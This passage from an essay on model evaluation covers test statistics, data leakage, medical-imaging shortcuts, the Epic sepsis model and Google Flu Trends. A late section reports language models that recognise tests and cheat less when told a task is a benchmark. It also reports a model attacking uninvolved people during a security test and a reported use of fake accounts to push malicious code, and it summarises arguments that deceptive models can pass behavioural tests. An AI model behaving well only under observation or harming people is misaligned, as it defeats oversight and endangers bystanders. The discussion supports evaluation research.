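| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 | 29% |

Waymo lists all three as reductions of 100%. In Los Angeles the record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people. In Atlanta, a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, according to a separate update (Waymo, 2026), so human drivers would also have had none nearly a third of the time. Waymo doesn't claim statistical significance for serious crashes there, only for the more frequent crashes that set off an airbag or injure someone.

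### What the missing cases cost

The rule of three also puts a price on certainty. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million labelled cases with no failures, and the bill depends on the cost of a label:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed | At a hundredth of a cent each | At $1 each | At $1,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 cents | $300 | $300,000 |
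| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300 | $3 million | $3 billion |

An advertiser who gets labels from clicks can collect enough data for any row of this table, while a hospital that has to follow each patient for years might collect enough for only the first. People who disagree about whether good test scores are sufficient are often thinking of different columns.

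Rare failures also matter more in some uses than in others. A medical model that fails once in ten thousand cases may kill someone. If the advertiser's model fails as often, a few people see a useless advertisement, so the advertiser hardly needs the extensive testing that its plentiful data make easy.

### Using one test many times

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the analyst chose the model before looking at the test results. Analysts usually compare several models on the same test cases and keep the best, whose low error is probably due partly to luck. Suppose a hundred models predict the outcomes of 155 patients by coin flips. Each has a true error of 50%, but the best will probably have a test error of about 40%.

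One can allow for this by adding up the chances that each score is badly off. With k models the chance that any score misses by ε or more is at most 2ke^(−2nε²), so the margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)).

| Models compared | Margin with 155 cases | Margin with 10,000 cases | Margin with 1,000,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 2.0 points | 0.20 points |
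| 10,000 | 20 points | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |

The margin grows slowly with k because k is inside a logarithm. Comparing ten thousand models less than doubles it. This increase is negligible with a million test cases, but the margin with 155 was too wide to separate most models even before the increase.

Reuse can inflate a score much more when an analyst uses each score to design the next model. An analyst who knows nothing about the 155 patients could submit a hundred lists of coin flips as predictions, reverse every list that scores below 50%, and then predict for each patient whatever most of the lists predict. By luck, each list would then be right for about 53% of the test patients, and the combined vote for about 74%. On new patients, the vote would be right half the time. The error of 24 points is well outside the 16-point margin for a hundred models, because that margin assumes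 that the analyst fixed all the models in advance. With 10,000 test patients, the combined vote would score only about 53%, and with a million, 50.3%.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, let researchers measure how much harm reusing a test does in practice. For years researchers had compared their networks on the same 50,000 pictures, and many had designed new networks after studying the scores of old ones. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on it.

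Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the gaps between them were slightly wider on the new test. The newest networks didn't lose the most. They should have if researchers had been fitting their networks to the old pictures, since the designers of the newest networks had seen the most scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and that reuse of the old test explained little of the drop. The following year Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the new pictures to the old ones, which left about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

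The result is reassuring about large tests. For a thousand networks fixed in advance, the margin of error on 50,000 pictures is only about one percentage point, and the researchers' habit of adjusting their designs to the scores seems to have added little to it. The result doesn't show that a test of 155 patients can be reused safely. It also shows how hard it is to draw a second sample from the "same" population, even for people trying to do so.

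### When test information leaks into training

Information about the test cases can also reach a model directly, through the data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between inputs and outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship won't exist in the cases researchers want to draw conclusions about, so the test score is usually too high.

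Some leaks are obvious once someone points them out, as when one study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Others are easy to introduce by accident. An analyst may leave copies of the same case in both the training and test sets, or fill in missing values using averages over both. A common mistake with small data sets is to pick the most promising inputs using all the cases, and only then split the cases into training and test sets. The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulated this in their textbook with 50 cases and 5,000 inputs of pure noise. They chose the 100 inputs most correlated with the labels, then cross-validated a model that used them. The average error was 3%, although no model could do better than an error of 50% on new cases. With so few cases, some inputs were bound to match the labels well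 by chance, and because they were chosen using all the cases, they matched the test labels too.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed twelve papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, all of which had reported that complex models such as random forests performed much better than logistic regression. In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two others reused the resulting data. The fourth paper included inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

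Their paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found errors in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample.

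Being able to read the model helps with only some of these mistakes. A doctor would object to seeing blood-pressure drugs on a scorecard for blood pressure, and a loan officer would object to the card that used payments received so far. But a reader can't detect duplicate patients or badly filled gaps from the model itself. Someone has to inspect the data and the code to find them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the civil-war errors just by reading the papers, and they propose that researchers answer a sheet of 21 questions about how they kept the test separate.

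### Background knowledge as evidence

A held-out score leaves out everything people knew before the test. Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine the two. For two rival claims about the world,

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one claim than under the other.

Take the loan card that added a point towards default for high income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the card implies that 15% of high-income borrowers default, while an experienced loan officer expects 5% and would give odds of 50 to 1 on being right. Each default among such borrowers multiplies the odds in the card's favour by 15/5, or 3. Each repayment multiplies them by 85/95, or about 0.89. If 15% of the high-income borrowers in the test default, the odds change as follows:

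| High-income borrowers tested | Defaults | Likelihood ratio for the card | Odds after the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 12 to 1 for the officer |
| 40 | 6 | 17 | 3 to 1 for the officer |
| 60 | 9 | 68 | 1.4 to 1 for the card |
| 100 | 15 | 1,124 | 22 to 1 for the card |

The officer's experience has a fixed weight as evidence, while the weight of the test multiplies with every batch of borrowers. With 20 borrowers the officer should overrule the test, but with 100 should reconsider. This explains why sense-checking matters most when data are scarce, and why someone with a million relevant cases can mostly do without it.

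The calculation is only as good as the starting odds of 50 to 1. Experts can be overconfident, as surgeons were about radical mastectomy. If loan officers turn out to be right only twice as often as they are wrong in such disputes, the odds should start at 2 to 1, and 20 borrowers are enough to outweigh them. The officer's experience must also come from somewhere other than the loans in the test, or the same evidence counts twice. Some data have a likelihood ratio of 1 no matter how many cases there are. Records of asthmatics in intensive care are equally probable whether untreated asthmatics would die 5% of the time or 20%, so they can never outweigh what a doctor knows about untreated asthma.

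Background knowledge can enter through a model's form as well as through a reader's objections. In *Road Map for Choosing Between Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell points out that regression models usually start by assuming that the effects of the inputs add up. When that is roughly true, he says, a regression typically needs about 20 events, such as deaths, for each candidate input, while machine learning methods need about 200. By this rule, the 32 deaths in the hepatitis data could support a regression with one or two inputs, which fits Breiman's good result with variable 12 alone. But a forest with 19 inputs would need 3,800 deaths, and the forest still had the lowest error of all, so the rule is at best a rough guide. Foundation models for tables also bring in outside knowledge, though in a form nobody can read or question.

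Background knowledge would have to replace a great many tests to rule out very rare failures. If understanding a model is equivalent to m failure-free cases, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests drops from 3/n to roughly 3/(n + m). After 3,000 clean tests, lowering that bound to one in a million would take understanding equivalent to nearly three million more.

Engineers do sometimes know that much, because they know how a device's parts combine. Suppose a machine fails only if two parts both fail, and those parts fail independently. To show that the machine fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer can show that each part fails less than once in a thousand. That takes about 3,000 tests of each part instead of three million of the whole machine, at slightly lower confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that manufacturers can test airbags in a laboratory,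 through component tests and a limited number of crashes, because an airbag is simple and its working conditions are well defined. This works only if the failures are independent. If a cold night can disable both parts at once, the calculation is badly wrong, and the 6,000 separate tests would not reveal the error.

### Forecasts of variant CJD

Cox gave the British epidemic of variant CJD as one example where forecasting needs some understanding of the underlying process. People caught the disease by eating beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. The epidemic is now almost certainly over or nearly over, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

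The forecasters had a mechanism that anyone could read. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, describe its simplest form. If I(t) is the number of new infections at time t, and f(s) is the probability that symptoms take a time s to appear, then the number of new cases at time u is

c(u) = ∫ f(u − t) I(t) dt,

where the integral runs over all times before u. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third. For cattle, researchers had a good idea of two of them. By the start of 2001 Britain had confirmed over 177,000 cases of BSE, and experiments had shown roughly how long the disease took to appear. Forecasts that the team made in 1996 matched the next few years well.

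The researchers had only a few dozen human cases, and they didn't know how long symptoms took to appear or how many infections one diseased animal caused. Many combinations of the two fitted the early cases equally well. As an invented example, suppose fifty people have fallen ill within ten years of infection. If the incubation period averages 12 years with a standard deviation of 3.4, about 28% of those infected should be ill by then, which implies about 180 cases in all. If it averages 30 years with a standard deviation of 8, only about 0.6% should be ill, which implies about 8,000. Ghani and colleagues found about 15,000 scenarios consistent with the cases up to 1999. They said that researchers could learn nothing about the incubation period from case numbers alone until the epidemic had clearly peaked.

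Tissue samples helped little at first. Researchers tested 3,170 stored samples, mostly from appendixes, and found no sign of the disease. By the rule of three, as many as one person in a thousand could have been infected, or about 55,000 people in a population of 58 million. Ghani and colleagues calculated that if the test could detect infection only in the last half of the incubation period, the result added no information about the size of the epidemic.

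The team's forecasts changed quickly as deaths accumulated. The later figures come from Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, published in 2003:

| Forecast used cases up to the end of | Upper limit of the forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Over a million in total | 178 in total |
| 1999 | About 140,000 in total | 178 in total |
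| 2000 | About 50,000 still to come | About 94 |
| 2001 | About 7,000 still to come | About 74 |
| 2002 | 540 still to come | About 57 |

The total of 178 definite or probable cases comes from the national surveillance unit, NCJDRSU (2025), and covers the years to the end of 2023. The forecasts applied only to the 40% of people with the gene variant found in every patient tested at that time. Ingham (2003), writing for Agence France Presse, recalled that the forecast made in 2000 ranged from a few score deaths to 136,000. That range included the true number but was no help to anyone deciding how many hospital beds to plan for. The equation stayed essentially the same from 1997 to 2002. Ghani and colleagues attributed the sharp drop in the upper limit after 2000 solely to two years of falling deaths and the steady ages of the victims.

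The mechanism was still useful. Deaths rose from 3 in 1995 to 28 in 2000, and a curve fitted only to the six annual counts would probably have kept climbing just as the epidemic peaked. The model at least showed which missing facts mattered most, though it could not supply them.

Stronger assumptions would have narrowed the range. Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, assumed that all infections happened between 1980 and 1989 and that susceptibility fell steadily after the age of 15. They forecast a total of 205 cases, with an upper limit of 403, and the forecast was close to the actual total. They also estimated an average incubation period of 16.7 years, with a range of 12.4 to 23.2. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, used data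 from almost the whole epidemic and estimated 12.1 years, just below that range. The data available in 2001 could not have shown that these assumptions would turn out better than the looser ones.

Adding more mechanism to a model didn't always improve its forecasts. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, included infection through blood transfusions and later cases among people with other gene variants. Both additions were reasonable, and the model forecast a long tail with a peak of about 11 cases a year, with a range of 1 to 65. Roberts and colleagues cite a forecast from that year of 390 further cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Britain had seven cases between 2011 and 2023, and none since a patient who died in 2016. That patient is the only confirmed case with a different gene variant, so forecasts for the 60% of the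 population with other variants still depend on a single death. Roberts and colleagues give a 48% chance that there will be no more cases, and forecast an average of 2.7.

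## When the conditions of use differ from the test

The variant CJD forecasts improved because each year's deaths ruled out scenarios that had fitted the earlier figures. But more cases don't help us choose between rival models that make the same prediction for every case that can turn up.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest. Suppose that in a hospital's records every X-ray of a collapsed lung also shows a drain, and no other X-ray does. Model f detects the collapsed lung and model g detects the drain, so they give the same answer for every patient on file. In the emergency room, where patients don't have drains yet, f finds the collapsed lungs and g misses all of them.

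A held-out test can't distinguish f from g. Each label is equally probable whichever model has learned the right rule, so the likelihood ratio for each case is 1, and even a million X-rays would not change the odds. A doctor who knows that the drain is the treatment, not the disease, can choose between f and g immediately.

We can also work out how much a test leaves open. Suppose a share s of the cases in use are of a kind that never occurs in the test. Then

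R_use(f) = (1 − s) × R_test(f) + s × R_new(f).

With unlimited test data, we could measure R_test exactly, but R_new could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the test error is 5% and a tenth of the cases in use are new, the error in use could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. This range assumes that familiar cases keep the same outcomes, but the outcomes of pneumonia patients with asthma would have changed if a hospital had sent them home.

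Real records seldom match this example exactly, because doctors X-ray some patients before putting in the drain. If f and g disagree on a share d of the cases, a test needs about 3/d cases for a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. If d is one in ten thousand, that is 30,000 X-rays. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the drain can test it on X-rays without one, and a few dozen might be enough. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a check of this kind on two large public collections, where models did worse when the test excluded images with drains.

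### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Such models belong to one Rashomon set. The procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, but they can perform very differently once conditions change.

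To demonstrate this, they trained the same image network 50 times on the ImageNet photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets things like the network's starting weights. They then scored all 50 networks on the usual test pictures and on altered copies of them.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
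| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The average falls because the altered pictures are harder for all the networks. The networks also differ more from one another, as the last column shows. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about half a point apart on unaltered pictures and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Choosing the network with the highest score on unaltered pictures would not help a developer get a better score on altered ones, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two scores.

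A larger network, first trained on hundreds of millions of other pictures, did much better. It averaged 86.2% on unaltered pictures and 55.5% on pixelated ones. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for pixelation but was 1.9 points for changed contrast, so more data and a bigger network reduced the problem but did not remove it.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a change that happens in practice, when a clinic buys a new camera. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. The copies performed alike on the usual test, but their AUCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera that had supplied no training data. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even though there were only 287 such pictures. A clinic with that camera could not tell from the usual test how well its copy would perform, but it could find out by labelling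 a few hundred pictures.

Being able to read a model doesn't prevent underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

per day, and the early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.1, so that cases double every week. One possibility is D = 2 and β = 0.6. Another is D = 20 and β = 0.15. Both fit the early weeks equally well, but working the model through to the peak gives about 1.5% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second.

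Anyone can read both versions, and neither looks absurd. To choose between them, epidemiologists need to know how long patients stay infectious. As with variant CJD, the deciding fact has to come from outside the case counts.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that find pneumonia in chest X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

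The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's held-out X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and in most of these pairs the positive X-ray came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using only the hospital, gives an AUC of 0.861.

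Zech and colleagues trained another network only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of a picture were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether a pneumonia network would use such clues, the team built training sets. In every set 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each of the two hospitals varied from set to set.

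| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the held-out test, but it did no better on the Indiana X-rays. Its score in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641, which might be due to chance because those X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The gap between 0.899 on the held-out test and 0.641 in Indiana is far too big to be due to chance.

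Looking at the data would have been enough to raise suspicion of this, since one hospital's pneumonia rate was almost thirty times the other's. Heat maps did point to the corner tokens, but nobody could have found the problem by reading the network's roughly seven million parameters. Looking at the data was also informative within Mount Sinai, where a network could tell emergency-room X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The team later inspected the images by eye and found that the departments used scanners from different makers and that one department's files had inverted colours.

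Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on data with a worse version of this flaw. They took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so the source alone revealed the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Their data combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The model did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Much simpler models did not transfer any better.

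Heat maps of the network highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between the X-rays of an infected patient and an uninfected one. In the pair they describe, the swap multiplied the odds the network gave that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million. Only about four in a thousand random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

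DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing at other hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. A network can distinguish men from women in an X-ray at any hospital, so if more men than women have the disease in all the data, part of its score will come from recognising men. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. A network that treated a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia might do well at many hospitals without giving doctors any new information.

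This is a good argument for inspection, though testing also played a part. The heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the marker, and the swap, which anyone could do without looking inside the network, confirmed it. Someone still had to recognise that a marker for left and right has nothing to do with COVID-19, which no test could show.

Later studies have found similar problems. Heat maps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* show a network responding to signs of disease in the lungs as well as to monitor wiring and written annotations. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second data set from the same institution that extended almost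 a year further into the pandemic.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives every hospital patient a running sepsis score. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About one alarm in eight was right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to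 0.83.

The model was a regression with fixed weights, so if Epic had not kept it secret, people could have read it and noticed that its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected their own suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results, along with training labels that did not match a clinical diagnosis of sepsis. A doctor who saw the list of inputs would probably have objected before any hospital installed the model. But nobody could have worked out from the weights that its AUC in Michigan would be 0.63.

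Epic's second version, released in 2022, is harder to read because it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital can also tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had changed the form of the model, the training labels and the local tuning together, so we can't tell which of these helped. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a readable form protects a model from losing accuracy at a new hospital.

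The right alarm threshold still depended on local conditions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare's hospitals in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Even with the right threshold for each place, only 13% to 26% of alarms were correct. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

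### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate from its search records how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), took a week or two to appear. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. If Q is the share of all searches that used one of these terms, and I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

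log(I / (1 − I)) = b₀ + b₁ log(Q / (1 − Q)).

On held-out weeks its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The following spring the model largely missed the first wave of swine flu, and Google revised the list of terms. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the new version's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. They also found that a forecast using only the CDC's figures from two weeks earlier had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information.

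The likely causes were changes in why people searched. Alarming news about flu leads healthy people to look up symptoms, and Google had altered its search page to suggest related health terms. The model had learned the relationship between how many people were ill and how often people searched, and that relationship then changed.

The formula was very simple, with two parameters and one input, although Google never published the full list of search terms. The engineers had also removed terms that matched the flu figures well for unrelated reasons, such as searches about high school basketball, whose season falls in winter. The remaining terms concerned flu symptoms, remedies and complications, and most readers would have approved of them. A thoughtful reader might have pointed out that people search for flu without having it, but could not have said how often they would do so in 2013.

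Google, however, could get the correct answers free every week and could have used them to check its estimates and correct the formula. The problem was mainly that Google didn't maintain the formula, and it stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Testing elsewhere, watching and rebuilding

People who trust tests can point out that tests exposed all of these failures. Tests at outside hospitals showed that the X-ray and sepsis models were worse than advertised, and comparisons with the CDC's weekly reports showed the same for Google's flu estimates. On this view, a test that doesn't match the conditions of use should be replaced with a better one.

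The easiest improvement is to train the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, as Breiman did with the ozone forecasts. This takes no extra work if the records have dates. It measures how well the model performs under changes that have already happened, which may not predict how well it will perform during a pandemic or with a new scanner.

Testing at another site costs more. The AUC of 0.815 that Zech and colleagues measured in Indiana had a margin of error of ±0.07, because it was based on just 39 pneumonia cases. At Indiana's rate of pneumonia, halving that margin would require labelling about 15,000 X-rays. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals can pay for this, but a single clinic probably can't. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients in the country.

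Monitoring a model in use depends on how fast labels arrive. Suppose a model's error rises from 5% to 8%. Someone needs about 380 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An advertiser collects those in seconds, but a hospital that sees 380 patients a year and predicts their five-year survival would wait until the sixth year.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm will count as false. This probably had little effect on the comparison of Epic's two versions, since sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals installed the new one, but it would matter more for a model that helped doctors prevent more cases.

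Credit scoring is a good example of routine monitoring and rebuilding. At Hoadley's company, analysts rebuilt scores every 18 to 24 months. His example score made predictions six months ahead, so the newest customers in the data dated from at least six months before a scorecard came into use, and about 30 months before its replacement arrived. A lender can usually tolerate the delay because its mistakes cost money that it can make up elsewhere.

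Besides rebuilding their scores, Hoadley's colleagues forced them to respond sensibly to late payments. If the problem is underspecified, so that many scorecards do equally well on the test sample, insisting on one that makes sense lowers accuracy there only slightly, and it may prevent unexpected errors when customers change. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a similar approach for neural networks and think it need not lower the held-out score. Analysts can impose such a rule even on a model they can't read, since programs that build sums of trees can force a prediction to rise or fall with a chosen input, but the analysts still have to know which direction is right.

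Designed stress tests can often make waiting unnecessary. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. An analyst can score a model separately on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. An analyst can also score it on data that differ in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera. In the third kind, the analyst alters one detail of a single case to see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

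Altering old cases takes little work when the correct answer stays the same. A blurred photograph of a chair still shows a chair, so nobody has to label it again. This doesn't work when the change affects the outcome. Editing the records of asthmatic patients to remove their intensive care wouldn't show who would have died without it.

Stress tests also cover only the changes that somebody has thought of. Among the 50 image networks, a good score on one kind of altered picture was a poor guide to the score on another, so a developer can't run one stress test and assume the model will pass the others. For people who prefer testing, knowledge of a model is most useful for choosing what to test. DeGrave's team tested the markers because heat maps had highlighted them, and a doctor who had seen the inputs to Epic's first model would have known to test it on patients who had not yet received antibiotics.

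### Models that can recognise a test

A hospital's records don't change because someone is checking a model. With large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, the test itself can alter what the model does. Developers test these models before release by giving them tasks in which they could misbehave, for example by cheating. If a model can tell that it is in a test, the developers measure

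P(misbehaviour | the model takes the task for a test),

while the public is interested in

P(misbehaviour | the model takes the task for real work).

Nothing guarantees that these are equal, and, as with the asthmatic patients, a larger test would measure only the first.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. It includes results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test before release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

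This figure shows that developers can't assume the model overlooks the possibility that it is being tested. But a model may consider this possibility without believing it, or notice a test without changing its behavior. We would also need to know how often the model considers the same thing during ordinary work. If that were 96% too, the thought would not distinguish tests from ordinary use.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related Anthropic model, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line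 reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% also comes from a test, which the model may sometimes have recognised without the added line, so the rate in real work could be different.

Anthropic's audit of its model Mythos 5.2 used readings of the model's internal state, and linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this does not show which way the choices changed or by how much. A developer could estimate both by running the same tasks with and without the signs of a test. This would be a stress test like those for images, but harder to do well because nobody has a complete list of the signs.

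The same uncertainty affects how people interpret progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising tests. As with the models that detect the lung and the drain, both explanations predict the same good behaviour in every test that the model recognises, so more such tests can't decide between them.

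When a model thinks it is being tested, its bad behaviour is more informative than its good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that such people were part of the test. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. A model that is wrong about being in a test can do real harm, so its belief is little reason to discount what it did.

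### Evaluating the developer's understanding

Before these results, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that behavioural tests would not be enough. He accepts them as a way to measure what a model can do, but is concerned about using them to test whether it is safe, because a model that was trying to deceive its testers would behave well in them. Catching a capable deceiver might be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive in the first place. He also worries that if passing behavioural tests became the official meaning of "safe", companies would have little reason to do more.

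Hubinger proposes that developers have to show evaluators that they understand what sort of model their training produced and why. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's abilities. He wants this in addition to behavioural tests, which he expects to catch many failures. A good enough account of why a training method should produce a safe model would count, even if the developer hadn't looked at the network's internals.

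The main difficulty, which Hubinger raises himself, is that nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model. With a scorecard, an examiner could ask the developer to work out the decision for any applicant by hand. The obvious substitute for a large language model is to ask the developer to predict how it will behave in new situations, but a developer could do that by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. A developer who can predict behaviour on tasks that people can test also might not be able to predict it in dangerous situations that people can't test.

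A score for understanding therefore has the same problem as a score for accuracy. If evaluators score a developer's explanations by their average accuracy on a narrow set of cases, the explanations may fail outside that set, as the X-ray models did. Hubinger wants a standard that covers the worst case instead, but says it isn't clear that anyone has yet understood a model well enough to meet one. As a fallback, he suggests requiring companies to explain, after each failure, exactly why it happened. Investigators could check the explanation against a known event, but this method works only for failures that people can recover from.

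## How well people find errors by inspecting a model

Hubinger wants developers to show that they understand their models, and Rudin wants doctors and judges to have models they can read. These proposals will prevent mistakes only if the people who examine a model correctly identify what is wrong with it. The pneumonia team did so when it recognized that a rule treating asthma as protective was wrong. Several groups have since run experiments to measure how often people succeed.

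### Pricing flats with and without the formula

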